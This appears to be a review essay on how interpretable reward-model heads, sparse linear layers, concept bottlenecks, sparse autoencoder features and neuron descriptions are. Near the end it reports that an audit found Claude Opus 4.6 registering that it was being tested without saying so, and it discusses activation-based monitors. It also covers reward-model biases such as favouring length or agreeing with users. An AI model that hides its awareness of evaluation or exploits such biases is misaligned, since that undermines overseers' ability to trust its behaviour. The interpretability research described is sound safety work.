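For any one prompt, the weights are fixed and R is still a linear readout of h, but another prompt gives a different readout. Nadaf's library represents ArmoRM by the average of the 19 readouts, which may be a direction that the model never uses. That probably explains why the ratios of slope to cosine vary by a factor of two for ArmoRM but are steady for Skywork. The gate is a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, and reading the weights it produces doesn't explain why it produces them.

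The label "helpfulness" explains part of the total score, but it doesn't explain the helpfulness rating itself. A helpfulness rating of 0.9 is a weighted sum of 4,096 unexplained activations, just like an ordinary head's score. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of multi-objective models.

It is also unclear what the label refers to. ArmoRM has two helpfulness objectives. One predicts the ratings of about 200 annotators in the United States, and the other predicts ratings by GPT-4, which followed different instructions. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because of these differences. Each readout predicts the ratings certain raters would give, so if those raters favored long answers, the readout will score long answers higher too. Most of the 19 objectives were highly correlated with verbosity, which is why the formula includes a penalty.

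Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected objective had no rank correlation with the verbosity objective over a large reference dataset. Four invented answers show that this condition is weaker than it sounds.

| Prompt | Length in words | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 1 |
| A | 200 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 0.5 |
| B | 400 | 1.5 |

Length and score have zero correlation here, whether computed on values or ranks, yet the longer answer scores higher on both prompts. The correlation mixes score differences within a prompt, which are the ones that matter, with differences between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to length corrections in general in *One Bias After Another*, and recommend checking the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

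### Whose preferences does the head describe?

A single head also conceals disagreement between people. If half of the raters like long answers and half dislike them, a model that fits everyone at once may give length no weight at all, which describes nobody. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, try to separate what people share from what they don't. They give user u the score

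r_u = h·V(w̄ + δ_u),

where h is Skywork's final activation vector, the columns of V are a few directions that all users share, w̄ holds the weights common to everyone, and δ_u is how far this user departs from them. The product Vw̄ is the population direction. The individual columns of V have no meaning, since they depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The fit used two collections of preferences that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. The individual terms δ_u did not help. On Community Alignment, setting them all to zero changed accuracy on new pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points. On both collections, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than another person's.

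A method that couldn't detect individual preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on artificial preferences. Among artificial users with known tastes, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When they added an artificial preference to the real PRISM activations, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can evidently find strong differences between users, but users may still differ in weaker ways, or in ways that these activations don't encode linearly.

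The population direction is more puzzling, because it hardly resembles Skywork's own head.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine between population direction and head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of the head (%) | 59.0 | 63.6 |
| Accuracy of the population direction (%) | 63.3 | 70.5 |

The two directions are almost at right angles, but they rank answers similarly. This is possible whenever activations vary more along some directions than others. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances 9 and 1. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that the population wants something different from what the head rewards. Eldagla and colleagues also report that the two directions share almost none of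 their top 50 sparse-autoencoder features, but they computed that overlap from the same weights.

The difference in accuracy is better evidence, because it shows that Skywork's activations contain information about these people's choices that its head doesn't use. Some of the advantage is specific to each collection, however, since the population direction was fitted to each one and the head to neither. The direction fitted to PRISM did worse than the head on Community Alignment.

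To describe the population direction in words, they had two language models each write contrasting examples of six concepts from identical instructions. The two models' vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.67, and for "repetition" the cosine was −0.25. Whether the population appears to like or dislike repetition therefore depends on which model wrote the examples. The same caveat applies to the concept cosines in Nadaf's study.

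They also found a fault in the public code for LoRe, an earlier method of the same kind. The code formatted every rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, and every chosen answer as plain text. Accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98% to about 59% once they corrected the formatting. The Bradley–Terry loss rewards whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and in this data the punctuation separated them.

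### Replacing the activations with named features

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the features themselves readable. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discarded the layers above it, and placed the reward head directly on the autoencoder's features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M.

Their largest model has M = 65,536 features, but at most 192 are active at once, so each score is a sum of at most 192 terms. They had GPT-4o describe features from the texts that activated them. A feature labelled as harmful actions and advice had a negative weight, and one labelled as ethical considerations had a positive weight.

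The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when the autoencoder's encoder started from random weights. This shows that the learned features are useful for scoring, but not that their labels are right. One of the three texts listed under "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the feature responds to polite closing lines, it should be labeled differently, and a reward model that gives higher scores for it is biased toward those lines. Zhang and colleagues also kept the encoder fixed while they trained the layers beneath it, so the features may no longer mean what they meant when the autoencoder learned them.

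They also multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to risky questions and hardly changed for everything else. The rise follows from the equation, since they had chosen a feature that is often active on such answers. The lack of change elsewhere is more informative because it means the feature is seldom or only weakly active on other text.

*BiasReducer* (2026) assumes that a sparse decomposition alone can't establish which feature represents which attribute. It adds supervision, for example by rewriting answers to be longer or shorter and training one feature to follow the change. This at least ties the feature's label to a deliberate edit.

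### Biases behind a single number

A reward model's score alone doesn't show how much it depends on even easily counted attributes of a response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the attributes that reward models may favour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), the scores of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model had a correlation of 0.49 with length.

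Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models otherwise got right, they favoured the wrong answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

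They tried to remove each bias by deleting one direction p just before the head, namely the mean difference between, say, long and short correct answers, scaled to length one. The score becomes

w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h,

so the deletion amounts to giving the model a new head. In the older model, it reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The features were good enough to judge these answers without the length bias, and the fault lay in how the head weighted them.

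The same repair failed for agreement with the user. Deleting the agreement direction also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right, and it had other drawbacks. Agreement and correctness seem to overlap along that direction by the time the activations reach the head, so this change to the weights can't separate them. Both the remedy and the explanation would have to come from earlier layers.

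In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) intervened in those layers. They made 500 pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted with headings and bold text and the other plain, and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that responded to the difference. Across six reward models, suppressing the ten strongest features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of a benchmark designed to expose style bias. This is good evidence that those features influence the score.

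They conclude that formatting bias sits mainly in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only the first ten layers. Their autoencoders came from the original language model and could not accurately reconstruct the reward model's activations above layer 9. Training had presumably changed the upper layers, which are closest to the head, the most. The search could establish where the bias enters, but not what happens to it in the higher layers.

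A statement such as "60% of this score comes from length" also depends on which answers are scored. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on an attribute as that attribute's coefficient in a regression of the scores on length, confidence and other attributes over a particular set of answers. A different set gives different coefficients, even with the same head, and training a language model against the scores changes the set. When they subtracted a penalty for length from one reward model's scores and trained a small language model on the result, its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and fewer of its answers to open-ended factual questions were correct. None of 30 published methods for removing a bias from reward models came with the evidence needed to rule out replacing one bias with another in this way.

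## Does a linear layer over unexplained features help people understand a network?

Whether a linear model is easier to understand than a deep network depends on what "understand" means, as Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A linear model with too many inputs isn't simulatable, and one with heavily processed inputs isn't decomposable.

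The final layer of a deep network usually fails both tests. In ResNet-50, it scores 1,000 classes from 2,048 learned features, so it has about two million weights, and none of the features has a name. Lipton grants linear models one clear advantage, that their training provably converges to a unique solution. This guarantee applies to the last layer on its own, but not to the layers beneath it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that for important decisions, developers should build models people can follow, because any separate explanation of an opaque model will sometimes be wrong. She also argues that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful variables, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences.

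Meaningful inputs help people notice when a model would be dangerous to use. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor can see that it would be dangerous to use this model to decide whom to treat first, but only because the input is called "asthma". If the negative weight were on an unexplained feature, labeled only "feature 1,407", nobody could raise the same objection.

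Even when features have names, their weights can be misleading. As Lipton notes, vaccination can have a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model includes old age. Rudin's advice is also hard to apply to photographs and text, where the raw inputs are pixels or tokens and nobody has a ready list of meaningful variables.

### Making the last layer sparse

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the learned features and tried to make the last layer small enough to inspect. They froze a trained network and fitted a new final layer with the elastic net. For a numerical target, this method chooses the weights w that minimise

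½ × (average squared error) + λ[½(1 − α)‖w‖² + α‖w‖₁],

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the mix. With α = 0 this is ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them zero. The absolute penalty removes weak features altogether.

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have variance 1, their covariances with the target are 0.30 and 0.04, and λ is 0.05. Ridge regression (α = 0) gives them weights of 0.286 and 0.038, while the lasso (α = 1) gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.

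Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers with different penalties and kept the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For the standard ResNet-50, about 20 features per class were enough, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%.

They also checked whether the largest weights are a fair summary of each layer. The table gives accuracy with all the features, with only those with the largest weights (ten for ImageNet, five for sentiment), and with only the remaining features.

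| Task and layer | All (%) | Largest weights only (%) | The rest only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Sentiment, dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| Sentiment, sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

The five largest weights in the dense sentiment layer are almost useless as a summary of it. With only those five features, the layer barely beats guessing, and removing them lowers its accuracy by just 0.2 points. One of the three most heavily weighted features for positive sentiment responded to negative words. The sparse layer's predictions, by contrast, depend entirely on five features.

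### What helped people guess?

Wong and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people understood the sparse layer better than the dense one. In each task, a worker saw five randomly chosen features that the layer used for some class, along with each feature's weight and pictures of what activates it. The worker wasn't told the class but had to choose which of three photographs matched it best. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, even if the photograph actually showed something else. Over 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

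The two layers differed only in their weights, and therefore in which features the workers saw. Both layers were linear and workers saw pictures in both conditions, so neither linearity nor the pictures alone can explain the difference in results. The result for the dense layer is indistinguishable from guessing, given a margin of error of about 3 points, so a linear layer with pictures of its features was not enough.

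Sparsity helped partly because it let workers see more of the calculation. The five features they saw were about a quarter of the features the sparse layer uses for a class, but only 0.2% of those the dense layer uses. Workers couldn't calculate the weighted sum in either condition, because they saw the weights but not the photographs' activations. They presumably looked for the photograph that most resembled the pictures.

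Linearity may still have helped indirectly, because it makes a sparse layer practical to fit and lets each feature contribute separately to the output. To measure this, a study would need another group of workers who see a few features combined by a nonlinear rule, such as a small decision tree.

The high accuracy and the clearest feature pictures also come from different networks. Feature pictures from standard image networks are often hard to interpret, so the paper's main examples come from a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its images. Making that network's last layer sparse lowered its accuracy from 61.23% to 59.99%.

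Wong and colleagues used a sparse layer to examine a classifier of toxic comments, whose developers had tried to stop it from treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. Identity words made up 43% of the words that illustrated the features counting against toxicity, which suggested that the developers had overcorrected. The researchers then added "christianity" to toxic sentences. In three examples, the score fell from 0.51 or 0.52 to between 0.45 and 0.49, just below the threshold for a toxic comment. The changes were small and the sentences started close to the threshold, but unlike the guessing game, these results are evidence that the score depended on the added word.

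### Five features with equal weights

*QPM* (2025) goes further than the sparse layers of 2021 by giving each class about five features, each with a weight of 1, so the score for a class is their sum. An optimiser chooses the features and assigns them to classes, and the network then trains further with those assignments fixed. *CHiQPM* (2025), a later model of the same kind, presents pictures as evidence that its features are "general concept detectors".

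In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained QPMs on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found that some features responded to both. To separate the bird and car responses, they recorded which of the network's internal units were on or off whenever a feature was active, compressed each pattern to a single number, and looked for clusters. Birds and cars fell into different clusters every time, although the method had no information about which classes were birds. They then replaced each mixed feature with one feature per cluster and connected each class only to the one relevant to it.

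Birds and cars are an easy case because they have so little in common, but splitting also helped on ImageNet. A classifier can return a list of classes long enough to include the right one with a chosen probability, and a better classifier needs shorter lists. To include the right class 88% of the time, the split model needed lists 66% as long as the original's. This shows that the mixed features had been adding to the scores of the wrong classes, but it doesn't show that people can name the new features correctly.

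A sum of five equally weighted features is about as simple as a readout can be, so whatever is still hard to understand must come from the features. QPM's design may have contributed to this difficulty. The model has fewer features than classes, and the final training makes each feature work for every class assigned to it, even if those classes have little in common.

### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck model has named features from the start. Its encoder predicts whether each concept on a list is present, and a linear layer computes the answer from those predictions. A user who disagrees with one of these predictions can change it and see how that affects the answer.

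Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether concept bottleneck models help people make decisions. In the first of two studies, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and was right about 80% of the emails each person saw.

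| Help from the model | People's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 76 |
| The model's answer | 81 |
| The answer and the concepts | 83 |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83 |

All three kinds of help were better than none, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The concepts seem to have been most useful when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

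A second study asked people to tell apart two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concept bottlenecks help only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people change them. They measured whether people made better decisions, whereas Wong and colleagues measured whether people could predict the model. Being able to predict a model may not improve decisions, because someone who predicts it perfectly may still not know when to overrule it.

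Even named features can overwhelm people if there are too many. In a study for *Clarity* (2026), participants saw up to 70 concepts, coloured by whether they supported or opposed the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. When a model showed a noisy mixture of supporting and opposing concepts, its answer seemed arbitrary. The names can also be wrong. For one photograph, a selection method chose 54 concepts, of which only 11 were present.

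### Information that leaks through a concept

A concept's value can contain information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose two species of sparrow both have striped chests. The encoder gives "striped chest" a value of 0.9 for the first species and 0.7 for the second, so it correctly detects stripes in both. A linear layer that computes 10 × value − 8 gives scores of 1 and −1, which separates the species. The displayed explanation would be that stripes decided the answer, although both species have them.

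This leakage also makes corrections misleading. If a user looks at the second bird, sees stripes and raises the stripe value from 0.7 to 1, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the answer changes to the wrong species.

Training the encoder and the linear layer together encourages leakage, because the encoder can improve the final answer by passing on extra information. One remedy, used by Bogani and colleagues, is to train the linear layer separately on the true concept labels. Both sparrows then have a value of exactly 1 for "striped" during training, so the layer can't learn to separate them by their stripes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another, which also requires the model to predict the encoder's value from the concept. One prediction for "striped" can't match both 0.9 and 0.7, so training would push the two values together.

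Preventing leakage can reduce accuracy. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that a concept bottleneck may be less accurate than an ordinary network if the answer depends strongly on a concept that isn't on the list. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to tolerate leakage when their list of concepts is incomplete, which is also when the displayed explanation omits the most.

A concept's name also doesn't establish what its value tracks. Bogani and colleagues detected each concept with a classifier fitted to a frozen network's activations, so the classifier, like a probe, could track something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself.

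### Names added afterwards

Sparse autoencoders need no list in advance because they find features first and people name them afterwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method finds interpretable features even in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial language model.

Saurez and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines. This is disappointing for detecting concepts, because if the features matched the concepts people care about, each concept would already have its own entry, and a readout over them might be expected to beat an ordinary probe. The features may still help people understand the model, since two readouts can be equally accurate even if people can describe the inputs to only one of them.

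A more serious problem is that people can find plausible names for features even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders and probes can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

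Some of those names may be accurate, since random layers preserve much of their input, but they would reveal nothing about what the network had learned. Researchers can check for this by naming the features of an untrained copy in the same way and comparing how well the two sets of names predict new activations.

### Tracing a feature

A feature's name describes the inputs that activate it. To learn where the feature comes from, researchers have to trace which earlier units drive it. They can also trace which later units respond to it.

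One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, became famous for responding to both cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Nick Cammarata, who helped study the network, now says the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. If he is right, "cats and cars" is an accurate list of examples but a poor explanation, because it wouldn't lead anyone to expect a response to other V-shaped objects or a weaker response to a cat seen from behind.

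*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) generalises from cases like that of a language model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history explains a final list of inputs that would otherwise look arbitrary. Cammarata also reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1 become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to its design. In a preliminary audit of a modern language model, roughly 90% of neurons' strong activations, positive or negative, had one main function.

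These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far researchers look into weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The two percentages may conflict less than they seem to, because someone could describe most neurons individually without knowing how they combine to produce a single answer.

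*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, provides better tests. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random, so a description as vague as "American geography" might pass the test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

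Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is harder because a model has to predict, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron responds to each token. They removed a neuron, which damaged the network's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with the predicted values. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The test also shows whether errors in the predicted values matter to the rest of the network.

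They also traced the circuits around neurons and sorted each neuron's strong activations by the upstream units that drove them and the downstream units that used them. Most neurons had only one such role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tracing can separate two uses of a neuron that would otherwise share one name, and show whether two inputs that seem unrelated activate it through the same upstream units. MonoQPM's clusters similarly separate birds from cars by the pattern of units that were active when the feature responded.

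### Translating activations into text

Tracing every feature through a large model is much more ambitious than tracing one. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, the team announced a shift towards safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such translations already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

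Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to make such translations. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test but hadn't mentioned it. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

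Researchers have learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders, but the autoencoders' outputs "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it. A written description is much easier to read, but it can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. In principle, the copy of the model that writes the description and the copy that rebuilds the vector from it could learn to use "angry" to mean something else, and the rebuilt vectors would be just as accurate. Neither copy is linear, so a reader can't check the translation between vectors and words by hand, as they could a weighted sum.
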